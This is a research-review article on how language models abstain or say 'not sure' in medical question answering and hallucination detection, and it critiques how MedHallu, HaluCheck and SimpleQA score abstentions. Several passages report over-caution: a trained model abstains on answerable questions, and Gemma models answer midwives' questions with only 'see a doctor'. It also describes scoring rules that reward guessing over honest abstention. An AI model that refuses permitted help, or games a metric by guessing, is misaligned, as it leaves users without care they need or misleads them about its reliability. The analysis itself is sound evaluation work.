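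The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the largest changes are too large for chance to explain.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the model already abstaining occasionally. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite replied "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training. There were therefore almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by first training the model on examples in which the answer was "I don't know".

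### Refusal or self-knowledge

Critics object that such training may teach a model to refuse more often without teaching it what it doesn't know. In one of Jha and colleagues' examples, the trained Granite model was asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. The monitor is a heat-sensitive label with a square inside a circle, and the vaccine is usable while the circle is darker than the square. The answer key has "Colour of outer circle is darker than inner square", but the model chose "I Don't Know" on the grounds that the question lacked context. Jha and colleagues present this as a correct abstention on an underspecified question. The wording is loose, but the question has an answer, and someone who knew the label would probably have found it.

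In another example, the model had to pick the inherited syndrome that is not linked to a certain adrenal tumour. It correctly ruled out two of the four options and then abstained, as a cautious student might in a progress test. A guess between the remaining two had a 50% chance of being right, which made answering at least as good as abstaining at every reward the researchers tried when training Granite this way. Other abstentions avoided errors. On one mathematics problem, the model derived 3/8, expressed doubt about its reasoning and abstained. The right answer was 1/2.

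Qwen seems to have learned to abstain somewhat selectively, though it lost about one right answer for every error it avoided. Compared with the untrained version, the version with a reward of 0.3 gave 17.4 points fewer right answers and 17.0 points fewer wrong ones. Roughly half of its extra abstentions therefore replaced right answers, whereas about 70% would have if it had abstained at random.

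Granite learned to abstain without learning which questions it would get wrong. In one version, the researchers first trained it on medical questions with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know", which could teach it to abstain but not when. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25, it abstained on 21% of questions, and 49% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 48% for the untrained model. Jha and colleagues' "abstention recall" would not reveal this problem, because it divides abstentions by abstentions plus wrong answers. It therefore counts every abstention as justified, and a model that never answers scores 100%.

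A fairer test is to compare models that answer the same number of questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does this for methods that include TruthRL, a 2025 training scheme that gives zero reward for abstaining. The paper ranks the answers of a model without abstention training by confidence and keeps only the top ones, as many as the abstention-trained model gave. If the abstention-trained model's answers are no more accurate than these, its training has only made it answer less often.

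*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a variable penalty for errors, and its tests include medical questions. Changing the penalty changed how cautious the models were, but models trained for one fixed penalty outperformed a single model meant to adjust to any penalty. This weakens the case for the open rubric, which is appealing because one model could serve every level of risk. A hospital might instead need one model for drug doses and another for general advice. The paper leaves penalties for unnecessary abstention to future work.

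Moon reports a similar problem with OLMo 3 7B, an open model trained to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. It did not consistently follow thresholds absent from its training, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A model that can reliably identify which questions it can answer correctly should not stop abstaining after such a small change.

All these experiments trained models to answer questions. The closest evidence for detectors comes from Terven and colleagues, whose separately trained selector reduced errors when training the model itself did not. That favours keeping the decision to abstain outside the model that answers. Moon tried a simpler version, which used questions with known answers to correct the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, then applied the threshold to the corrected estimate. At a threshold of 50%, this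 beat the line offering "I abstain" when the correction used the same kind of questions as the test. When the correction was made on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, it did worse than that line at a threshold of 75%.

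## The view that uncertainty should be measured rather than asked for

Terven's selector and Moon's correction moved the decision to abstain outside the model that answers. Some researchers would go further and stop asking models whether they are sure. To them, "not sure" is generated text, shaped by the same training as any other reply. They would have a system abstain when an outside measurement, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its reply or the disagreement among repeated answers, crosses a limit.

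### Stated and measured confidence

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did. The model answered "YES" every time, so its replies did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. But a model picks each word by scoring the possible ones, and "YES" tended to beat "NO" by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. The margin had an AUROC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a wider margin than a randomly chosen invalid one about 89% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Requiring a wider margin before counting a reply as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

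This task is similar to hallucination detection, and some of MedHallu's detectors may have had the same fault. Qwen2.5-3B flagged nearly every answer once it had the passage, but its probabilities might still have separated the true answers from the false ones.

Asking models to state their confidence as a number does not seem to recover the lost information. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared two ways of predicting whether a model's answer was wrong. Confidence stated on a scale of 0 to 100 had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.59, while the probability that the model assigned to its answer being true had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. The prompt told models to use the full scale and avoid round numbers, but they gave only 3 to 19 different values.

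*Not One Belief* (2026) describes a study by Kumaran that suggests one reason to measure uncertainty rather than ask for it. A model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would go on to abstain than of whether it was right, while calibrated word probabilities tracked correctness. Stated confidence can still be useful, since models' scores in RiskEval improved when Wang and colleagues applied a threshold to it themselves.

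### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Machcha and colleagues used to measure uncertainty, can also trigger abstention. The system abstains whenever its shortlist of likely answers contains more than one answer.

The method starts with a calibration set, which is a collection of questions with known answers. Each question gets a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer a low probability. The cut-off is the score that about 90% of the scores are at or below. With 99 questions, this is the 90th lowest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

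Suppose the cut-off is 0.82. For a new question, the system keeps every answer with a score of 0.82 or less, which means a probability of at least 18%. In this made-up example, the model has to choose the cause of a patient's small, pale red blood cells.

| Possible cause | Probability | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron deficiency | 0.52 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Thalassaemia trait | 0.27 | 0.73 | Yes |
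| Chronic disease | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| Lead poisoning | 0.06 | 0.94 | No |

Two answers remain on the shortlist, so the system abstains. If a blood test then showed low iron stores and the probability of iron deficiency rose to 0.90, only that answer would remain and the system would give it. A detector has only two possible verdicts, "hallucinated" and "sound", so a shortlist containing both is the measured equivalent of "not sure".

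The method guarantees that shortlists will include the right answer at least 90% of the time. Researchers also call this rate coverage, but it is different from the share of items that get a definite verdict. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to any single patient. For example, if nine in ten questions concern common conditions and the rest concern rare ones, shortlists could include the right answer 96% of the time for common conditions and only 36% of the time for rare ones, and the average would still be 90%.

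The guarantee also does not limit the error rate among the answers that the system gives. Suppose the shortlist is down to one answer for 400 of 1,000 questions, and 80 of those answers are wrong. If only 20 of the other 600 shortlists omit the right answer, there are 100 misses in 1,000, so the guarantee holds even though one in five of the answers given is wrong. Someone who cares mainly about confident errors would need to set the cut-off by the error rate itself, as conformal abstention does.

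The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. A cut-off based on licensing exams may fail on real patients, and one hospital's cut-off may fail at another whose patients are older. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving more weight to calibration questions that are close in meaning to the new ones. When the subject changed in tests on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, this kept the inclusion rate closer to its target than the standard method did. Reweighting can't help much when a patient is unlike anyone in the calibration set.

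### Semantic entropy

Conformal prediction in this form needs a fixed list of answers, which most real questions don't have. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, offer a method for answers in free text. They ask a model the same question ten times, at a setting that lets its answers vary. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, using the same two-way test of implication as MedHallu's paraphrase check. Finally, they measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

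SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of the answers in group c or, in a simpler "discrete" version, the share of answers that fall in it. For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If ten answers split six to four between these two, the entropy is 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. The system abstains when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

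One of the study's five datasets, BioASQ, consists of biomedical questions. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 70B said in one answer that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton and in another that it regulates the exchange of DNA when egg and sperm cells form. The protein actually transports lipids. Because the answers differed in meaning, semantic entropy correctly flagged a likely error. Its average AUROC across all five datasets and six models was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true and 0.687 for a classifier that read the model's internal state. The article reports the separate BioASQ score only in its supplement, so these averages are only indirect evidence about medicine.

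Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, applied the method to 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o answered each question 15 times, and the researchers discarded the questions whose answers had high entropy. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions were left.

Most of this gain came from dropping the hardest kinds of question. GPT-4o was right on 13.6% of questions about abnormalities and 34.0% of those asking for a diagnosis, and the filter removed all but 40 of these 331 questions. The other 375 asked about the type of scan, the angle of view or the organ shown. A rule to answer only those 375 would have reached 74.1% accuracy and answered more questions than the filter allowed. The filter also helped within this easier group. On questions about organs, for example,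 which radiologists rarely need help to recognise, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 77.3%, though GPT-4o then answered only 75 of 125.

Semantic entropy also measures the uncertainty of the system that produced an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. It can't be applied directly to MedHallu's false answers, because Qwen2.5-14B was instructed to write them, and resampling it would not reveal uncertainty about the facts.

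### Errors that a model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. A model that learned the old belief about lazy eye could repeat it in all ten samples. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method targets arbitrary errors, not consistent ones learned from training data. In the radiology study, GPT-4.1's answers to 31 questions about abnormalities passed the stricter filter, and 28 of them were wrong.

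*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that varied across 15 samples from errors repeated in all of them. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the first kind and 0.36 to 0.54 on the second. The low scores follow almost by definition, since no correct answer can have lower entropy than an error that never varies. The more important finding is that, in the Qwen and Llama families, varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Semantic entropy may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

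Repeated errors also seem to be common where a model is most confident. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of confident errors persisted over ten resamplings. When the models gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another.

A second model can help detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. When Tan and colleagues added signals from a second model to their detector, its AUROC on repeated errors rose in every test, for instance from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. This is encouraging for separate detectors in general, since one concern is that they might share the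 answerer's mistakes.

### Second Guess

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tests for instability with only two prompts. The first asks a multiple-choice question with four options, and the second repeats it with "I don't know" added at a random position. The system keeps the answer if the model gives it both times and abstains otherwise, even if the second reply is another definite answer. The method assumes that an extra option will not sway a model that knows the answer.

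The test used four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, from common sense to graduate-level science. Each model answered 100 questions per set. These are the combined results.

| | Asked once | Second Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 956 | 807 |
| Wrong answers given | 644 | 322 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 471 |

Second Guess halved the errors but also lost 149 right answers. About 68% of its abstentions replaced errors, compared with the 40% expected from random abstention, so it identified doubtful answers to some extent.

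The models chose "I don't know" only 32 times in 1,600. The other 439 abstentions came from switches between definite answers, so the extra option was useful almost entirely because adding it changed which definite answer the models gave. This is good evidence that behaviour can reveal doubt that a model does not report. But the researchers did not test whether rearranging the options or adding an irrelevant fifth one would have the same effect, so the words "I don't know" may have played no part in the switches.

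They also tried asking each model to check its own answer. They compared the methods by "composite risk", the total of wrong answers given and right answers withheld. It was 40.3% for asking once, 32.6% for self-checking and 29.4% for Second Guess. The figure for self-checking is too low because it leaves out the right answers that self-checking withheld. On the common-sense questions, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave 80 right answers before checking and 58 after, but its composite risk includes none of the 22 it lost. With these losses included, the average is about 38.5%, so self-checking barely helped.

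Second Guess helped less when models were already accurate. Qwen3-4B got 86% of the common-sense questions right, and on those questions the method removed three errors and three right answers. None of the question sets was specifically medical, and the models could not reason in writing before they answered. Half of the errors also persisted across both prompts, so Second Guess, like semantic entropy, has difficulty detecting mistakes that a model makes consistently.

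### Attention to the source text

A model's internal activity gives some indication of whether it is using the document it was given. As the model writes each word, it assigns weights, called attention, to the earlier text, and these determine how much each part influences the next word. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used these weights to check summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations.

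For each word in a summary, the system averages the attention weights from every part of the model, adds them up within each sentence of the source, and records the highest total. It then combines these totals over the words of each summary sentence into a "groundedness" score. A low score means the model's attention was spread thinly rather than concentrated on a particular part of the source. The system withholds low-scoring sentences for a clinician to review.

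With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, 61.7% of summary sentences were faithful to the source. Withholding the 20% with the lowest scores raised this to 72.6%, and withholding 60% raised it to 80.4%. The result at 20% implies that about 82% of the withheld sentences were unfaithful. But the system caught only about 43% of all the unfaithful sentences, and more than a quarter of the sentences it kept were not fully supported.

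The method worked poorly on Qwen3-8B, a general model. Faithfulness rose from 62.2% to only 64–65% when the system withheld a moderate amount of the output, and fell below 62.2% when it kept less than a fifth. A simple comparison of meaning between summary and source detected this model's errors better, with an AUROC of 0.697 against 0.586 for the method.

Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training makes attention more informative. That is possible, but HuatuoGPT was built from a different Qwen model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of medical training. The faithfulness labels came from Claude Opus 4.6, with a manual check of 100 sentences. Attention shows which text a model drew on, but not whether it got the meaning right. A summary that dropped the "not" from a finding about liver tumours could still score well, because the model would have attended to the correct sentence.

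### Hidden states

Some researchers look for uncertainty in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. They hope the hidden states indicate an error even when the reply doesn't.

Recent work suggests that hidden states mostly add little to the output probabilities. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, a probe on the smallest model had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the margin between "YES" and "NO". For an 8-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 0.008. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over simple prompt features such as category. In *Knowing Without Naming*, probes scored 0.58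 to 0.72, lower than the measured probability of "true". The failure rate of five other models on a question was a better predictor than the probe, which suggests that a probe may partly detect how hard a question is.

One draft of *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers used 50 questions with known answers to find a direction in the hidden states that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer's wording. That probability is a weak baseline because a true answer can be phrased in an unlikely way, and they did not test the probability that the model gives to the answer being true. The method also depended on the format. When they used it to choose among a model's free-text answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%.

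Hidden states may be most useful for errors that a model repeats. Armstrong and colleagues saw their largest gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 28.7% to 80.4%. On the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied, probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for the probability of "true". Both results required labelled examples of the same kind of question, which a hospital would have to collect for itself.

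### Cost and access

Most of the measured alternatives to a "not sure" option need more computation, more access to the model or a set of labelled questions.

| Method | Work per question | Access needed | Labelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not sure" option | One reply | Text only | None |
| Second Guess | Two replies | Text only | None |
| Semantic entropy (discrete) | 10–15 replies, plus comparisons of meaning | Text only | Only to choose the limit |
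| Conformal prediction | One reply | Probability of each option | A calibration set |
| Groundedness | One reply | Attention weights | Only to choose the limit |
| Hidden-state probe | One pass through the model | Hidden states | About 50 or more |

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could use any of these methods, but one that pays for a commercial model usually sees only the text and sometimes a few probabilities. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because the company does not release the probabilities that conformal prediction needs.

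Semantic entropy avoids the problem of access but is expensive. Wienholt and colleagues put the cost at about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, roughly a hundred times the cost of a single answer. With enough requests running at once, the whole process took about six seconds instead of three. Generating the 15 answers cost only $0.11. The other $0.61 went on comparing every pair of answers in both directions, which takes 210 checks. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a new answer need only be compared with one member of each existing group, which takes 28 checks when all 15 answers agree.

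## Do the reported gains in precision and F1 show better detection?

A "not sure" option uses fewer resources than any of the measured alternatives, so it matters whether its reported gains are real. Pandit and colleagues write in MedHallu's abstract that giving detectors the source passage and the option improves precision and F1 "by up to 38%". They publish both scores for every detector, but not the counts of right and wrong verdicts used to calculate them. Either score can rise without better detection, and once a detector abstains, F1 also depends on how the researchers treat the items it declined.

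### The origin of the 38%

Pandit and colleagues do not say which comparison produced the figure. It probably comes from Llama3-Med42-8B, whose F1 rose by 0.381 with the passage, the largest change in the paper's main table. But that is a gain of 38 percentage points, which is 92% of the starting score of 0.416.

Elsewhere in the table, the passage raised F1 by about 38% in relative terms for two detectors, GPT-4o mini (38.6%) and Qwen2.5-14B (37.6%). Several other detectors had larger relative gains, so "up to 38%" would be wrong.

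Whichever comparison Pandit and colleagues used, the 38-point figure is almost no evidence about abstention. Llama3-Med42-8B never had the "not sure" option, and the option alone added at most 0.146 to any detector's F1. The two aids together added at most 0.333, for Qwen2.5-7B. The figure doesn't describe precision either, which rose by only 0.027 for Llama3-Med42-8B and by at most 0.294 for any detector with the passage. The published version of the paper repeats the claim unchanged.

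### A detector that flags everything

A gain in F1 means little without a baseline. If a share π of the answers are hallucinated, a detector that flags every answer has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

A detector that labels every answer as hallucinated gets an F1 of 0.667 when half the answers are hallucinated. Without the passage, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.737, but MedHallu's other 13 detectors scored lower. Even with the passage, OpenBioLLM-8B and BioMistral-7B scored below 0.667.

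This comparison depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated. The paper does not state that share, but other users' versions of the data support an even split. *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (2026) lists 1,388 hallucinated and 1,420 supported answers in its processed version of MedHallu. AIMS lists 2,000 items for a test it describes as "on 1000", which would fit two answers per question.

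The published scores also imply that at most about 52% of the answers in the set were hallucinated. When given the passage, Qwen2.5-3B caught about 99% of the hallucinated answers at a precision of 0.514. A higher share of hallucinated answers would leave too few sound answers to account for its false alarms. The calculations below assume an even split between hallucinated and sound answers.

Falling below 0.667 does not make a detector useless. F1 ignores the sound answers that a detector correctly passes, so it is generous to detectors that flag nearly everything and harsh on those that flag little. To see which kind a detector is, a reader needs its recall, which follows from the definition of F1:

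F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so R = F1 × P/(2P − F1)

Without the passage, Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 0.791 and an F1 of 0.522, which imply a recall of about 0.39. Out of 500 hallucinated and 500 sound answers, it would have flagged 195 of the hallucinated ones and 51 of the sound ones, and 64% of its verdicts would have been right. Qwen2.5-3B had a higher F1, 0.606, but it flagged about 78% of the hallucinated answers and 80% of the sound ones, so only 49% of its verdicts were right, no better than chance.

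Qwen2.5-3B had a higher F1 than Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B only because it flagged far more answers. Pandit and colleagues cite this F1 as evidence that a model's size "is not necessarily linked to its detection capabilities", but each of the larger models got 63% to 65% of its verdicts right.

Using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, would have avoided the mistake. Llama-3.1-8B has a macro-F1 of about 0.62 and Qwen2.5-3B about 0.45, while a detector that flags everything scores 0.33.

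Simple agreement with human labels can also mislead when one label dominates. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar and how Ren chose a model to grade its answers. The candidate models judged whether answers met criteria that physicians had already marked as "met" or "not met". A grader that always replied "met" would have agreed with the physicians' consensus on 85.2% of the criteria, more than GPT-5 (71.8%) or gpt-oss-120b (81.6%), the grader Ren chose. Ren therefore checked the "met" and "not met" criteria separately. GPT-5 rejected 81.9% of the criteria that physicians had marked "not met" and gpt-oss-120b rejected 67.9%, while a grader that always replied "met" would have rejected none.

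### What the passage's gains amount to

The same arithmetic gives the share of right verdicts with and without the passage, which is a plainer measure of detection than F1.

| Detector | Change in F1 | Right verdicts without | Right verdicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | +0.381 | 61% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.275 | 64% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | +0.140 | 73% | 88% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | +0.078 | 52% | 53% |
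| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.070 | 49% | 53% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | −0.060 | 49% | 54% |

Llama3-Med42-8B's gain of 38 points in F1 corresponds to 20 more correct verdicts per 100. This is a large improvement, but GPT-4o gained about 15 per 100, and the difference between the two models looks much bigger in F1, where Llama3-Med42-8B's gain is almost three times GPT-4o's. Llama3-Med42-8B had more to gain in F1 because it initially flagged so few answers that its score was very low.

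BioMistral-7B's F1 rose by 0.078, but its accuracy barely changed. OpenBioLLM-8B became more accurate even though its F1 fell, because it raised fewer false alarms. All 14 detectors were more accurate with the passage, although these two and Qwen2.5-3B remained close to chance. The passage therefore does improve detection for most of the detectors.

A single score also hides which errors a detector misses. When Pandit and colleagues broke down the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy was 54% on incomplete answers, 68.8% on misread questions and 76.6% on fabricated evidence. Misread questions make up about three-quarters of the set, so they dominate the overall score. A hospital worried about treatment advice that omits something essential would learn little from it. (The figure for fabricated evidence is less certain, since the set has only 49 such answers.)

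### Four ways to score "not sure"

Abstentions make the scores even harder to interpret. Suppose two detectors each judge 100 answers, half of them hallucinated. Detector A never abstains and gets 76 right and 24 wrong. Detector B gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and replies "not sure" to the other 30. These numbers are invented, but all four scoring rules in the table are in use.

| Rule | Detector A | Detector B |
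|---|---|---|
| Leave out abstentions | 76.0% | 85.7% |
| Count abstentions as errors | 76.0% | 60.0% |
| Give each abstention half a point | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| c@1 | 76.0% | 78.0% |

Detector B wins under two of the rules and loses under the other two, although its verdicts are the same throughout.

Anselmo Peñas and Alvaro Rodrigo proposed c@1 in 2011 for question-answering systems that may leave questions blank. It gives each blank a credit equal to the system's share of right answers over the whole test:

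c@1 = (right + abstentions × right/total)/total

Detector B scores (60 + 30 × 0.60)/100, or 78%, on this measure. A detector that abstained on every answer would score zero. If each abstention earned half a point instead, that detector would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

F1 has the same problem. Suppose detector A's errors are split equally between missed hallucinations and false alarms, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.76. Detector B's counts are as follows.

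| | Flags it | Passes it | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answer | 28 | 5 | 17 |
| Sound answer | 5 | 32 | 13 |

Detector B's precision is 28 out of 33, or 85%. Its F1 is 0.85 if abstentions are left out. If the 17 hallucinated answers it declined to judge count as missed, its recall drops to 56% and its F1 to 0.67. For a hospital that withholds every answer the detector does not pass, "not sure" works as a flag, so recall would be 90%, precision 71% and F1 0.80. The right way to count abstentions depends on what happens to the unjudged answers, so no single method in a benchmark will suit every user.

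### The rule behind MedHallu's scores

Pandit and colleagues do not say how they scored "not sure" answers, but GPT-4o's results show that the published scores must leave them out. With the "not sure" option and no passage, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.796 and an F1 of 0.795, which give a recall of 0.794. If that were a share of all the hallucinated answers, GPT-4o would have flagged 397 of the 500 in every 1,000 items, but it gave a definite verdict on only 339 items. "Not sure" cannot have counted as a flag either, because 661 flags could include at most 500 hallucinated answers, for a precision of no more than 0.76. Qwen2.5-14B's results also suggest that the scores leave out abstentions.

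GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but the first figure covers all the items and the second covers only the 339, about a third, that it chose to judge. If those 339 were split evenly between hallucinated and sound answers, it caught about 135 of the 500 hallucinated answers, compared with 376 when it had to judge every item. Counting the hallucinated answers it didn't judge as missed would lower its F1 to about 0.40. With the most favourable split of the 339, its F1 would still be only 0.57.

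The 0.795 score shows how far a user can trust GPT-4o's verdict when it gives one, and the 0.40 score shows how much of the checking it does unaided, so neither is the true score. The "not sure" option seems to have made the verdicts somewhat more reliable, but it did not make GPT-4o better at finding hallucinated answers across the whole set.

### Why half a point never rewards abstention

HaluCheck, the general-knowledge benchmark, gives 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "Uncertain". Qiu and colleagues explain that an uncertain reply is better than a wrong guess but worth less than a right one. But with only two possible verdicts, a detector can never raise its expected score by abstaining.

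Let p be the probability that a text contains a hallucination, given the information available to the detector. Flagging the text has an expected score of p, and passing it has an expected score of 1 − p. The two add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5, the score for "Uncertain". Guessing the likelier verdict is therefore always at least as good as abstaining, and the two tie only when p is exactly 0.5. Abstaining can help only a detector whose verdicts would otherwise be wrong more than half the time.

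The rule affects HaluCheck's ranking. On English texts about real subjects, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 71.0% and GPT-5 Mini 65.3%. GPT-5 Mini's definite verdicts were more often right, but it answered "Uncertain" on more than half the texts. Random guesses on those texts would have given the same score on average, and better-than-chance guesses would have raised it. Its low rank may therefore be due as much to abstaining as to weaker detection.

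Rewarding abstention would take a larger credit or a penalty for errors, as in the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues propose.

In a two-way choice, abstaining can raise a detector's c@1, but how much depends on how accurate the detector already is. Detector A, with 76 right out of 100, would gain by withholding a verdict that had less than about a 75% chance of being right. A detector with 50 right out of 100 would gain nothing by withholding even a verdict no better than a coin toss. The weaker detector has more reason to abstain but gets less credit for it, and c@1 does not account for the harm a mistake could do to a patient.

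### SimpleQA's scores

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its "correct given attempted" score leaves out the abstentions, so a model could reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. To prevent this, SimpleQA also has an F-score, the harmonic mean of that figure and the share of all questions answered correctly. With c right answers and w wrong ones out of N questions, it simplifies to

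F = 2c/(N + c + w)

This F-score differs from a detector's F1 because it combines two measures of right answers and does not separate missed hallucinations from false alarms. Detector A would score 76.0% by this formula, and detector B would score 70.6%.

The F-score still rewards guessing. Each extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. Since F cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 50%, so the F-score gives a detector choosing between two verdicts no more reason to abstain than HaluCheck's half point does.

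For open questions, guessing can raise the F-score even when few of the guesses are right. The results that Kalai and colleagues report give GPT-5-mini an accuracy of 43% on the questions it attempted and o4-mini 21%, but their F-scores were close, at 23.4% and 20.9%. Extra guesses would have raised GPT-5-mini's F-score if more than about 12% of them had been right. When GPT-5-mini was prompted to make its best guess, only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so its F-score fell slightly, to 22.0%.

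In 2025, researchers at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA. They removed duplicates and faulty answer keys, balanced the topics and revised the instructions for the model that grades the replies. These changes make the grades more trustworthy, but the main measure is still the F-score, which leaves models an incentive to guess.

### Refusals counted as hallucinations

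A detector can also distort the results by treating an answerer's abstention as a hallucination. If a midwife asks how to treat an infection and the assistant only tells her to consult a doctor, the reply may be useless, but it contains no false claim.

Ren ran into this problem when testing how faithfully the Zanzibar assistant follows its sources. Several models answered 2,989 questions about mothers and newborns with the right guideline passages in the prompt. Ren wanted to count answers that contradicted the passages and answers that added clinical claims the passages did not support. The grader from the earlier test, gpt-oss-120b, failed because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, also flagged many of them. Ren kept Lynx as a first filter and had GPT-5 classify each flag by cause.

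The table shows the sorted flags for two small models under two prompts. The original prompt often led the assistant's main model, Gemma 4, to reply "see a doctor". The revised prompt required concrete treatment advice before any referral.

| Model and prompt | Contradictions and unsupported claims | Omissions and refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 79 | 90 | 169 |
| Gemma 4, revised | 99 | 33 | 132 |
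| Gemma 3n, original | 187 | 61 | 248 |
| Gemma 3n, revised | 193 | 133 | 326 |

With the revised prompt, the share of Gemma 4's answers that were flagged fell from 5.7% to 4.4%, but the share that were real failures rose from 2.6% to 3.3%. That rise is small enough to be chance, but it gives no evidence that the prompt made Gemma 4 more faithful. For Gemma 3n, total flags rose by almost a third, while real failures hardly changed. Most of the extra flags were refusals, which rose from 14 to 103.

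These counts also have weaknesses. Ren puts Lynx's precision at 0.36 to 0.57, but the published breakdown, which omits a few unclear cases, implies 0.47 to 0.93 across the nine combinations of model and prompt. Lynx also misses failures. To estimate the full failure rate, Ren had GPT-5 re-read 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed for each combination. For Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, the estimate under one prompt was 96.0%, but its confirmed rate was 0.97%, the lowest in the study.

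Ren attributes the gap to long answers containing sound medical detail that the three passages omit, and so relies on the confirmed rate. This is a fair reason to distrust 96.0% as a measure of false advice. But a strict faithfulness rule counts such details as unsupported, so 0.97% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often the model departs from its sources.

A detector with MedHallu's prompt would probably mistake refusals for hallucinations. Under that prompt, it should flag replies that are off-topic or that make untrue claims "without providing correct information". A model that learned to say "I don't know" could therefore appear to hallucinate more even while making fewer false statements.

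### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest improvement would be to publish the counts, as in the table for detector B. They show how many hallucinated and sound answers a detector flagged, passed and declined to judge, so readers could use them to calculate precision, recall, coverage and any of the scores above. MedHallu publishes F1, precision and coverage, and readers could work out the remaining counts if it also gave the number of hallucinated answers among those the detector judged. Ren's breakdown is detailed enough that readers can recalculate the results under a different definition of hallucination.

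Counts alone do not show whether the "not sure" option picked out the right items. That requires comparing the detectors at the same coverage. Suppose detector A gives a confidence score with each verdict, and 7 of its 70 most confident verdicts are wrong. Its error rate at 70% coverage is then 10%, lower than detector B's 14%, so a cut-off on A's confidence would work better than B's "not sure" replies. If 14 of those 70 verdicts were wrong, B would be better at that coverage. Withholding 30 of A's verdicts at random would leave its expected error rate at 24%, so beating random abstention is only a minimum standard.

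Repeating the calculation at every level of coverage gives an error–coverage curve. A "not sure" option usually gives a single point on that graph, and the option is worth having if the point lies below the curve for the same detector without it. Error rates for each type of question should accompany the curve, because a detector can also lower its overall error rate by declining whole categories of questions. This accounts for most of the gain in the radiology study by Wienholt and colleagues.

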